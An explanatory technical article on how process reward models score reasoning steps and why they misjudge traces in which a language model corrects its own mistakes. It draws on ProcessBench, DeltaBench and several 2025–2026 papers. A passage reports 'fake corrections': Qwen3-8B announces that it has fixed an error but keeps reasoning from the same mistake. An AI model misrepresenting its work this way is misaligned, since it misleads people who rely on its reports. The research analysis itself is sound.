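# How standard process reward models misjudge self-corrected reasoning traces

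## What does a process reward model score, and what is a self-corrected trace?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that grades each step of a written solution. Given a problem, usually a mathematical one, and a language model's solution, it gives each step a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the step is to be correct. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several solutions, to steer a model while it is writing, and to reward good steps during reinforcement learning. PRMs became popular in 2022 and 2023, when language models wrote short solutions and an early mistake usually made everything after it wrong. Developers have since trained models to write far longer solutions, in which they make mistakes, notice them, and fix them. PRMs trained on the older kind of solution often grade the newer kind badly.

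### A trace with a mistake in it

When solving a problem, a language model normally writes out its working before it gives the answer. This full working is the *trace* (often called the "chain of thought"), and a *step* is one segment of it. For example, suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by neither 4 nor 6, and it writes the following:

1. From 1 to 60 there are 15 multiples of 4.
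2. There are 10 multiples of 6.
3. So 25 numbers are divisible by at least one of the two.
4. That leaves 60 − 25 = 35 numbers divisible by neither.
5. Wait, the 5 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so I counted them twice. The figure should be 20, not 25.
6. The answer is 60 − 20 = 40.

Step 3 is wrong because it counts the multiples of both numbers (12, 24, 36, 48 and 60) twice. Step 4 subtracts correctly but starts from the wrong figure, so its result is wrong too. In step 5 the model notices the double count and corrects it, reaching the right answer, 40. A *self-corrected trace* is one like this, which contains an error that the model later repairs or abandons, and ends with the right answer. The definition excludes solutions that reach the right answer with an error the model never repaired, for example because two errors cancel out.

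Real traces are less tidy, like the 11-step example in *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), in which a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5, the model divides time by distance instead of distance by time, and gets 0.625 for a runner who covered 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time. It ranks the runners by that figure in steps 6 and 7, then rechecks its calculations in step 8 without catching the error. In step 9 it corrects the speed to 1.6, which changes the answer, and steps 10 and 11 confirm the new ranking. OpenAI's o1 model, which Yang and colleagues used as a grader, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and the other seven right.

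The steps that a process reward model scores are segments of text whose boundaries researchers choose. Most split the text at blank lines. Yang and colleagues object that in a long trace this divides single thoughts and increases the number of steps, so they had a language model split the text by meaning instead.

### One score or many

The older kind of scorer, the *outcome reward model* (ORM), gives one score to a whole solution and learns only from whether the final answer was right. Its labels take almost no effort to produce, since a program can compare the answer with the key. But a solution that gets to the right answer by bad reasoning counts as good, and a "wrong" label does not show where the solution went wrong.

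Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this second weakness is the serious one. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label gives an ORM little information, whereas step labels show a PRM where the first error occurs. They had people label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, then tested both kinds of scorer on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question to choose from. The PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%, while a plain majority vote was right 61.3% of the time. The two scorers were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not come only from step labels, but a smaller experiment on identical solutions also favored step labels.

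The advantage may not carry over to other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on questions from 14 fields, including law and health, and an ORM did about as well as a PRM with the same classifier design.

### How the classifier works

The usual PRM is a language model adapted to score each step of a solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took models from Alibaba's Qwen family that could already solve mathematics problems and replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single number. The number at the last token of each step (a token is a word or a piece of one) is that step's score. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-predicting part and trained it to predict a label at the same spot,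 which is nearly equivalent. Either way, the model scores every step in one pass over the solution. Some PRMs write out a check of each step before scoring it, but the plain classifier is the standard design.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_{1:t}$ is the text of steps 1 through $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $r_t$ can serve as the probability that step $t$ is correct.

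Training compares these probabilities with labels. For a solution of $T$ steps the standard loss, the per-step binary cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the label of step $t$, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any given step. If the step is correct, the cost is $-\log r_t$: a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are what training punishes most. The training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to bring the average loss over all the solutions down. Many developers also stop the sum at the first incorrect step. Lee and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this, which is that once one step is wrong every later step is wrong too. In the example about 4 and 6 the assumption holds as far as step 4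 and fails at step 5.

The subscript in $s_{1:t}$ means the classifier scores each step without access to later ones, so step 3 gets the same score whether or not a repair follows. When the classifier scores step 5, its input includes both the false 25 and the false 35, and it has to recognize that the new line overrules them. A few designs let later steps affect the scores of earlier ones. BiPRM, included in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, does this by adding a second reading from right to left.

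The word "correct" is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues separate a PRM proper, which judges whether the current step is right, from a value model, which estimates the chance that the solution will end with the right answer. In practice people confuse the two, and the way developers collect labels determines which one they get. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which makes its scorer closer to a value model, though the paper and others call it a PRM. The two readings can give step 3 different scores. The claim that 25 numbers are divisible by 4 or 6 is false, but a model that habitually checks its work may have a good chance of reaching 40 from there.

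### From step scores to a choice

Suppose a PRM judges all six steps well, giving 0.9 to each of the four right steps and 0.1 to steps 3 and 4. An *aggregation rule* turns these step scores into one score for the trace. The minimum rule takes the lowest step score, here 0.1. The product rule multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that every step is right, here about 0.007. The mean rule averages them, here 0.63. The last-score rule uses only the final step's score, here 0.9.

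So the same step judgments can make the trace look worthless or excellent. Under the minimum rule, the trace ties with a solution that stops at step 4 and answers 35, even though the imaginary PRM judged every step correctly.

On short solutions, the rule for combining step scores hardly mattered. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of a set of competition-style problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect, which depended on what the PRM had learned to predict. For PRMs that estimate future success, as value models do, the last score worked clearly better because the estimate at the final step already takes all the earlier steps into account. For PRMs trained on direct judgments of each step, by people or by a language model, the product and the minimum worked better.

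The simplest use of the resulting score is *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling N complete solutions to a problem and returning the one that scores highest. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting got 66.2% right on average, and their largest PRM got 69.3%. At least one of the eight solutions was right in 74.7% of cases, which is the most any selector could get.

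Best-of-N only tests whether the chosen answer is right, so it is a weak test of how well a scorer judges individual steps. A scorer can do well by evaluating the final line and ignoring the rest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some do this, because with four of the open PRMs they examined, the lowest score in a solution fell on its last step more than 40% of the time.

*Guided search* uses the step scores earlier, while the solution is still being written. In its common form, beam search, the language model proposes several next steps for each of a few unfinished solutions, the PRM scores them all, and only the highest-scoring few are kept for the next round. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes this procedure. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) adds a variant called lookahead search, which extends each candidate by a few more steps and judges it by the PRM's score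 at that later point.

Beam search depends heavily on the quality of its scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran the same search with two scorers. With a PRM, keeping four candidates instead of one raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for a Mistral model, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. With perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model's text is under that same model, the wider search left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

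Guided search can also prevent self-correction. If the PRM rightly gives step 3 a low score, the search drops the solution before the model writes step 5.

### What reasoning models write

This caused little trouble while solutions were short and proceeded without backtracking. Wang and colleagues trained all their models on sequences of at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Later came reasoning models, which are trained to check and revise their own work. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which presents o1, describes a model that through reinforcement learning "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one fails. DeepSeek-R1 works similarly and writes out its full trace.

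*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes output of this kind as a long, loosely organized stretch of thinking followed by a short, polished, step-by-step answer. Only the answer resembles the text that PRMs learned from. The thinking branches, returns to earlier steps and revises assumptions. It is also less coherent overall, because each step often deals with one local point and does little to advance the overall reasoning.

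*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds a common structure in 400 R1 traces from four kinds of task. R1 restates the problem, works through a first attempt, reconsiders that attempt one or more times, and settles on an answer. The first and last steps take about the same time whatever the task, and the reconsidering makes some traces much longer than others. When R1 reconsiders, it sometimes revisits reasoning it has already done and sometimes abandons a new approach halfway. The traces that Yang and colleagues measured averaged 5,376 tokens on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and 12,908 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students.

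In the example about numbers divisible by 4 or 6, a standard PRM may reject the trace even though its answer is right, and prefer a smoother solution with a wrong answer. Correct step scores could be part of the reason, since step 3 deserves its low score and the minimum rule gives the whole trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. The problem is harder if the PRM also gives low scores to steps 5 and 6, which contain no errors.

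A PRM may score a self-corrected trace too low because of its training labels, since a classifier that never saw a correct step after an incorrect one had no chance to learn that a solution can recover. The wording may also be the cause, because lines that open with "Wait" and take back an earlier result are rare in polished solutions. Length may matter too, since every extra step is another chance for a low score by accident. The example here has only six steps, so if a PRM marks down step 5, the cause is probably not length. In a sixty-step trace all three could contribute, and the question is how much each one lowers the score.

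## When is a low score on a self-corrected trace a mistake?

Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the score should measure. Developers use PRM scores to judge at least three things: whether a step is valid, whether the argument as it now stands is sound, and how likely the trace is to end with the right answer. On a short solution without backtracking, these judgments rarely differ, because an early mistake usually spoils everything after it. Once a model can go back and correct mistakes, the same step can deserve a high score by one of these measures and a low score by another.

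### Three verdicts on six steps

Here is how the six steps about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6 come out on each count.

| Step | Is the step valid? | Is the argument now sound? | Chance of ending right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 15 multiples of 4 | Yes | Yes | Good |
| 2. There are 10 multiples of 6 | Yes | Yes | Good |
| 3. So 25 are divisible by at least one | No | No | Lower, by an amount that depends on the model |
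| 4. That leaves 60 − 25 = 35 | Depends on the definition | No | Lower |
| 5. The figure should be 20, not 25 | Yes | Yes | High |
| 6. The answer is 60 − 20 = 40 | Yes | Yes | Certain |

A score of 0.1 on step 3 correctly marks the step as wrong, but it may be far too low as an estimate of the chance that the trace will reach the right answer. Rollout labels, which come from sampling continuations of a step, estimate this chance. Researchers disagree about whether step 4, a correct subtraction from a false figure, is valid.

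At step 5, "the argument as it now stands" means the lines the model has not retracted. They give 15 multiples of 4, 10 multiples of 6, and 5 numbers in both groups, so 20 in all. The false 25 is still in the text, but the argument no longer depends on it.

Steps 5 and 6 are valid, leave the argument sound and make a right answer likely. A PRM misjudges a self-corrected trace when it gives low scores to steps that meet these three conditions. A low score for the whole trace doesn't by itself show that the PRM misjudged it, because the minimum rule can produce a low score from correct step scores.

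*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a PRM making this mistake. In one trace, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B works on a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. It splits the problem into two cases at step 66, contradicts its own assumption for Case 1 at step 90, and correctly gives up Case 1 at step 112. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, missed the contradiction and flagged the retraction.

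Across three kinds of puzzle, expert reviewers agreed with only 9% of this PRM's flags for unsupported deductions. They agreed with 78% of the flags from ARBOR, software that tracks what the trace has established so far. The PRM was trained on mathematics, so it may have misjudged puzzle steps for reasons unrelated to retractions.

### What the earliest-error task rewards

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of step judgments, avoids the question of repair by asking a scorer only to name the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models produced the solutions, which averaged between five and nine steps. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each,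 and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which too few annotators agreed. A scorer's grade, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

In the six-step example, the only correct answer is step 3. A PRM gives that answer if step 3 is the first step to score below the cutoff, so the task requires a low score there.

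The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value, so it is unclear whether to call it correct. Step 4 has the same problem, but steps 5 and 6 use the right value, 20. They also contain none of the kinds of error on the annotators' list, which covers miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions. A low score on step 5 or 6 is therefore wrong by the benchmark's own criteria for errors.

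ProcessBench does not penalize a PRM for giving low scores to steps that repair an earlier error. Suppose the first error in a six-step trace is at step 3. One PRM gives the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Both get full marks because their first low score is at step 3. A PRM can therefore do very well on ProcessBench and still reject every repair.

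The annotations also show that even short solutions can contain an error and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on the grade-school problems, 18.8% on a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two Olympiad-level sets. Because the annotators marked only the earliest error, these figures don't separate errors that the model later corrected from errors that it didn't.

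### The weakest link, and how to remove one

There is a stricter standard on which low scores for steps 5 and 6 come out correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step in it is correct. They want to train a PRM from final answers alone, and the principle connects the two: if the answer is wrong, at least one step must be. Because steps after an error are hard to label one by one, they label the text up to each step. Let $e_t = 1$ if the first $t$ steps contain an error anywhere, and $e_t = 0$ if they do not. (This reverses the usual convention, in which 1 means correct.) Adding more text cannot remove an error from the text that came before, so

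$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t \quad\text{and}\quad e_T = \max_t e_t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. For the six-step example the labels run 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A PRM that learned them perfectly would report an error at steps 5 and 6, and by its own standard it would be right.

Such a PRM's score reflects whether the trace has contained an error so far. That is enough to find the first error, but it is little help in judging whether step 5 is valid, whether the argument now holds, or whether the answer will be right. Jia and colleagues accept this limit and confine their main argument to reasoning without self-correction. They note that a repaired trace violates the principle because it contains a wrong step and still ends correctly.

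One proposal for traces with backtracking is to replace the text with a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow from one node to another means the second derives from the first. A graph contains an error if any node is false or does not follow from the nodes it derives from. Adding nodes cannot remove an error, but a step that backtracks can, by deleting the faulty nodes.

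In the example, steps 1 and 2 create the nodes "15" and "10". Step 3 adds "25", derived from both, and step 4 adds "35", derived from "25". The graph now contains an error. Step 5 deletes "25" and must also delete "35", which depends on it. Step 5 also adds "5 numbers in both groups" and "20", and step 6 adds "40". The graph's error labels after steps 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, which match the verdicts on whether the argument is sound.

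Jia and colleagues would then write out the surviving nodes as an ordinary solution with no retractions and score it with a PRM trained on ordinary solutions. Each step's score would be the change it makes in $f(G_t)$, the PRM's estimate of the probability that the graph after step $t$ contains an error. A fall from $f(G_{t-1})$ to $f(G_t)$ would mean the step helped, and a rise would mean it did harm. Step 3 would count as harmful, step 4 as neutral and step 5 as an improvement.

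No experiment has tested this proposal. The hard part is working out which nodes a step deletes, since "the figure should be 20, not 25" retracts the 25 openly and the 35 only by implication. Li and colleagues do something similar for puzzles. A language model classifies each step as, for example, deriving a result, opening a case or closing one, and a program then updates a tree of results, closing everything beneath a rejected assumption. The classifications were at least 89% accurate on each kind of puzzle. But a puzzle has a fixed list of entities and rules, which makes tracking the results much easier than for a free-form proof.

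### Reasons to distrust a repair

The argument so far favors scoring steps 5 and 6 generously, but a PRM that estimates the chance of success might reasonably keep its scores low after detecting an error. Models that go wrong may rarely recover, and a line that opens with "Wait" may be weak evidence that anything has changed.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a second look changes a wrong answer into a right one. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line where a trace arrived at a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they reviewed. The researchers call the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection.

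More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. DeltaBench, a benchmark of long reasoning traces, likewise rates about 67.8% of reflections as useless.

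The 2% figure makes the models look worse at repair than they are, because most first answers were already right and needed no correction. The share of wrong first answers that the models recovered is a fairer measure. Qwen3-8B went from 81.2% right on its first answer to 84.7% on its last, so it recovered 3.5 of the 18.8 percentage points available, or about 19%. That was the best of the eight models, and the worst recovered about 7%. Both figures subtract the right answers that reflection made wrong.

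The measure also misses any repair that comes before the first candidate answer. In the six-step example, the 35 in step 4 is a candidate answer, so the measure counts the change to 40 as a correction. If the model had fixed the double count right after step 3, before subtracting, the measure would have counted no correction. Models therefore repair more errors than these numbers show, but we can't tell from them how many more.

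Training on examples of correction did not make models much more likely to correct wrong answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on five versions of a dataset, varying the share of problems whose trace corrected a wrong answer from none to all. Across all five, the chance that a right candidate answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *FoE*, short for "Forest of Errors", their picture of how errors in a trace branch out from a few early ones. They compared the first complete solution in each trace with the later ones, using five models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding cases in which the first and later solutions were both right, Qwen3-8B's answers on the mathematics exam were wrong both times in 79.1% of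 cases, went from right to wrong in 15.5% and went from wrong to right in 5.4%.

The paper treats the first of these percentages as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but the total also includes cases that started out right. Among the cases that started out wrong, the repair rate is about 6% for Qwen3-8B and between 1% and 8% across all the models and both tests.

Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions did more harm than good, but Kang and colleagues found that the same model's (Qwen3-8B) accuracy on the same exam rose from 67.9% to 70.8% between its first and last answers. The results may differ partly because one study counts whole solutions and the other counts candidate answers. It is safer to conclude that wrong first answers are seldom corrected, since both studies support this.

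A model may announce a correction without making one. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts signaling an error into Qwen3-8B's traces on mathematics and science problems and sorted the responses into three classes. In a true correction, the model finds and fixes the error. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it changes the wording but keeps reasoning from the same mistake. If step 5 of the example were followed by "So the answer is 60 − 25 = 35", the correction would be fake.

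During the model's first solution, 67.1% of its corrections were true, 32.4% were fake and 0.5% were refusals. During later solutions, under 5% were true, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals. These figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model responding to a prompt. The proportions may be better when a model stops without being prompted, because it has at least identified a possible error.

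A second experiment in the same paper estimated the chance of success from partway through a solution. The researchers cut off solutions that had ended correctly at points between 10% and 80% of their length and had Qwen3-8B finish each one 100 times. The continuations went wrong 0.69% of the time for first solutions and 18.2% of the time for later ones. Later solutions are thus more fragile even when they succeed, although more than four in five of their continuations still ended correctly.

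Mistakes can also do harm after the model has abandoned them, by making it less likely to reach the right answer. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. For every model, traces with a larger share of steps in abandoned branches were less likely to be right than other traces on the same question. To test whether the branches caused the failures, they took traces that had reached wrong answers, cut them off just after an abandoned branch, and let the model continue with the branch either left in or deleted. Deleting the last abandoned branch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%, and deleting the first raised it from 20.9% to 29.4%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gains were 11 and 8 percentage points.

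Results from outside mathematics are similar. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer the best explanation for a set of observations, found more mid-trace backtracking in traces that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a correct one. In the puzzles of Li and colleagues, a trace in which the model derived something its earlier results did not permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as a trace of the same length on the same task without such a step.

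### A base rate, and what it leaves out

A hypothetical example shows why an error can be a bad sign even when models repair some of their errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, and a checker can find an error in 400 of them. The model truly repairs 100 of those 400, or a quarter, which is higher than the rates above.

| What the trace contains | Traces | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
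| No visible error | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| An error and a true correction | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| An error and a fake correction | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| An error and no correction | 240 | 0 | 0% |
| All traces | 1,000 | 630 | 63% |

Before reading a trace, a bettor should put the chance of a right answer at 63%. On learning only that the trace contains an error, the bettor should lower this to 22.5% (90 of 400), because errors are much more common among wrong traces (310 of 370, or 84%) than among right ones (90 of 630, or 14%). The 22.5% is a fair estimate of the chance of success at step 3, when the error is in the text but has not yet been repaired.

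Against the suspicious view, a verifier can also use the rest of the trace. If the trace contains a claimed correction of any kind, the chance rises to 90 out of 160, or 56%. If the verifier can confirm that the correction is true, the chance is 90%, the same as for a trace with no visible error. The base rate is appropriate when the only information is that an error occurred. At step 5, however, the text gives the reason for the change, and anyone can check that 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 are divisible by both 4 and 6, so a score that stays at 22.5% ignores relevant evidence.

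Some suspicion of self-corrected traces is still justified. The 90% for true corrections is an assumption, and experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that a real model would do somewhat worse after a wrong turn than without one. If a lot of work remained, a PRM might fairly score step 5 slightly lower for that reason. By step 6 no work remains, and the PRM only has to judge whether 40 is right. An intermediate score is also reasonable from a verifier that is poor at telling true corrections from fake ones. In this example, a calibrated score from such a verifier would be about 0.56.

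Fake corrections give the cleanest test of whether a PRM's scores account for the repair. Suppose two traces share the first five steps, including an error and the line that corrects it by replacing 25 with 20. One ends with 60 − 20 = 40. The other is a fake correction that still uses the old value and ends with 60 − 25 = 35. If a PRM gives both final steps a low score, only the score for the first is a mistake.

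## How much accuracy do standard models lose on self-corrected traces?

Nobody appears to have run that test on a standard PRM, but Yang and colleagues ran a simpler one. They built two sets of solutions that all end with the right answer, one where every step is correct and one where each solution contains wrong steps that the model later corrects. They ran three open 7-billion-parameter PRMs on both sets and counted how many solutions each PRM judged correct.

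| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 points |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 points |

The Qwen scorer was trained on a language model's judgments of each step, Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels, and the Skywork scorer was built on a Qwen mathematics model. The losses differ too much for a single figure to describe standard PRMs. The Qwen scorer wrongly rejects 2% of the error-free solutions and 12% of the self-corrected ones. Math-Shepherd wrongly rejects 21% of the error-free solutions and 73% of the self-corrected ones.

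These figures measure only how often the models wrongly reject solutions. Every solution in both sets reaches a correct answer, so a program that accepted everything would score 100% on each. Testing whether the Qwen scorer, at 88%, can tell good solutions from bad ones would also require solutions with a fake correction and a wrong answer, which Yang and colleagues did not have.

They also do not report how many solutions each set contains, which affects how to read the table. If there were 50 in each, the Qwen scorer's 10-point loss would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true loss might be almost nothing. The other two losses are too large to explain that way.

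The aggregation rule for this test is also unreported, and the choice of rule can reverse the meaning of the results. A perfect PRM would accept all the self-corrected solutions under the last-score rule but reject them all under the minimum rule, which would make Math-Shepherd's 27% the best result in the table.

The last score more likely decided the verdict on each solution. Yang and colleagues use it when they select among complete solutions. The Skywork scorer's results also suggest this, since it accepted 93% of error-free solutions here but only 35% of correct steps in a separate test by the same researchers. Their traces average 13 steps on a standard set of 500 competition problems. If a solution had to pass at every step, a scorer that rejects so many correct steps would accept very few solutions, unless the two tests used very different cutoffs. If the last score decided the verdict,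 the rejections were real mistakes, because the final step of these solutions is correct.

Apart from the repairs, the two sets may also differ in length and difficulty, because models make more mistakes and write more on harder problems. The traces that Yang and colleagues collected averaged 6.9 steps on grade-school problems and 25.8 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The researchers do not report matching the sets for length or difficulty, so some of the loss may come from longer text or harder mathematics.

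Lee and colleagues tried something similar with ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but still end correctly, and concluded that PRMs systematically miss recoveries. But the ProcessBench labels stop at the earliest error, so some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, without correcting the error.

### Two ways to misjudge a step

The separate test scores steps one at a time. Yang and colleagues took 800 solutions that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for the 500 competition problems and the 2024 AIME, and labeled every step using OpenAI's o1 and human annotators. Human checkers accepted a judgment only if both the verdict and the reason for it were sound. They accepted 96.3% of o1's judgments, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

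The labeling rules mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. The six steps in the example about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6 would be labeled right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right.

The researchers report precision, the share of a PRM's accepted steps that are correct, and recall, the share of correct steps that it accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Besides the three open PRMs, they tested two that they fine-tuned themselves, one on PRM800K (the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected) and one on the Math-Shepherd labels.

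| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Fine-tuned on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |

(The F1 for the PRM800K model looks like a slip, since its precision and recall give 0.769.)

Math-Shepherd and Skywork reject nearly two-thirds of correct steps, though the steps they accept are usually correct. The other three PRMs accept almost every correct step, but more than a third of the steps they accept are wrong.

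An F1 of 0.76 sounds respectable until one works out what a scorer could get without reading anything. Let $\pi$ be the share of all steps that are correct, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. A PRM accepts $R\pi$ of all steps correctly, and these make up a fraction $P$ of everything it accepts, so in total it accepts $R\pi/P$ of all steps. That cannot be more than 1, so

$$\pi \le \frac{P}{R}$$

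For the PRM tuned on Math-Shepherd data this gives $0.613/0.994$, or about 0.62. At most about 62% of the steps in the test were correct. A program that answered "correct" every time would have a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, which makes its F1

$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} \le \frac{2 \times 0.62}{1.62} \approx 0.76$$

The three lenient PRMs may do no better than a model that accepts every step, but only if the share of correct steps is near its upper limit. The researchers do not report that share. If half the steps were correct, accepting every step would score 0.67 and the three PRMs would do better, though the one tuned on Math-Shepherd data would still accept about 63% of the wrong steps. The PRM that Yang and colleagues trained on their own labels scores 0.828, which is higher than accepting every step would score in either case.

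This leniency may help explain the Qwen scorer's small accuracy loss in the first test. A scorer that misses an error won't mark the trace down for it, so the Qwen scorer may have accepted 88% of self-corrected solutions more because it missed the errors than because it detected the corrections.

The Qwen scorer is also lenient outside self-corrected reasoning traces. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports the scorer's results on PRMBench, a test made by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions. The scorer accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but caught only 30.7% of the wrong ones.

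The harsh PRMs' results may not be due to their training data. Math-Shepherd's own scorer accepts 37.6% of correct steps, while the PRM that Yang and colleagues tuned on the same data accepts 99.4%. The two may differ in their underlying model. The cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" could matter just as much, since a PRM whose scores all run low will reject many correct steps at a cutoff of 0.5 even if it ranks steps sensibly. Yang and colleagues do not give the cutoff. Their test also pools all correct steps, so the recall figures mix the repairs with ordinary steps that come before any error.

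### Long traces with human labels

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, the largest set of human judgments on long traces. It has 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens.

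Labeling each step of such a trace is tedious, so He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the steps into *sections*, each covering one subtask. Traces averaged 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked whether each section contained an error, was useful, or introduced a new strategy, and whether any reflection in it was correct. Three people annotated each trace and two more reviewed it, which cost about $15 per trace.

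DeltaBench measures how well a scorer finds errors in text that revisits its own earlier steps. Many papers cite it in discussions of self-corrected traces, but it is not a collection of them, because most of its traces don't end with a correct answer. The three models had answered about 65% of the available questions correctly, but the researchers used automatic checks to select traces that probably went wrong, so that the annotators would have errors to find.

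To turn PRM scores into verdicts, He and colleagues flag a section as wrong if its score falls below

$$t = \mu - \sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of that PRM's scores across the whole dataset and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. They chose this rule because a cutoff tuned on short solutions might not suit long ones. For each trace they compute precision, recall and F1 on the wrong sections, then average over traces. They also tried a second cutoff, set at the lowest 5% of scores. A third measure avoids cutoffs altogether, by checking how often the section with the lowest score in a trace really is wrong.

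| PRM | F1, main cutoff | F1, lowest-5% cutoff | Lowest-scoring section is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.0 | 30.9 | 13% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.5 | 29.7 | 9% |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 3.1 | 24.5 | 32% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2.2 | 23.5 | 32% |

The Skywork scorers have very low F1 in the main column, but much of that comes from the cutoff. Changing the cutoff raises the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 from 2.2 to 23.5 without changing the scores it gives each section. The section it scores lowest contains an error in almost a third of traces, compared with 9% and 13% for the two Llama scorers, which beat it on F1. In a trace of 16 sections with one error, picking a section at random would find the error about 6% of the time, so the Llama scorers are hardly better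 than guessing.

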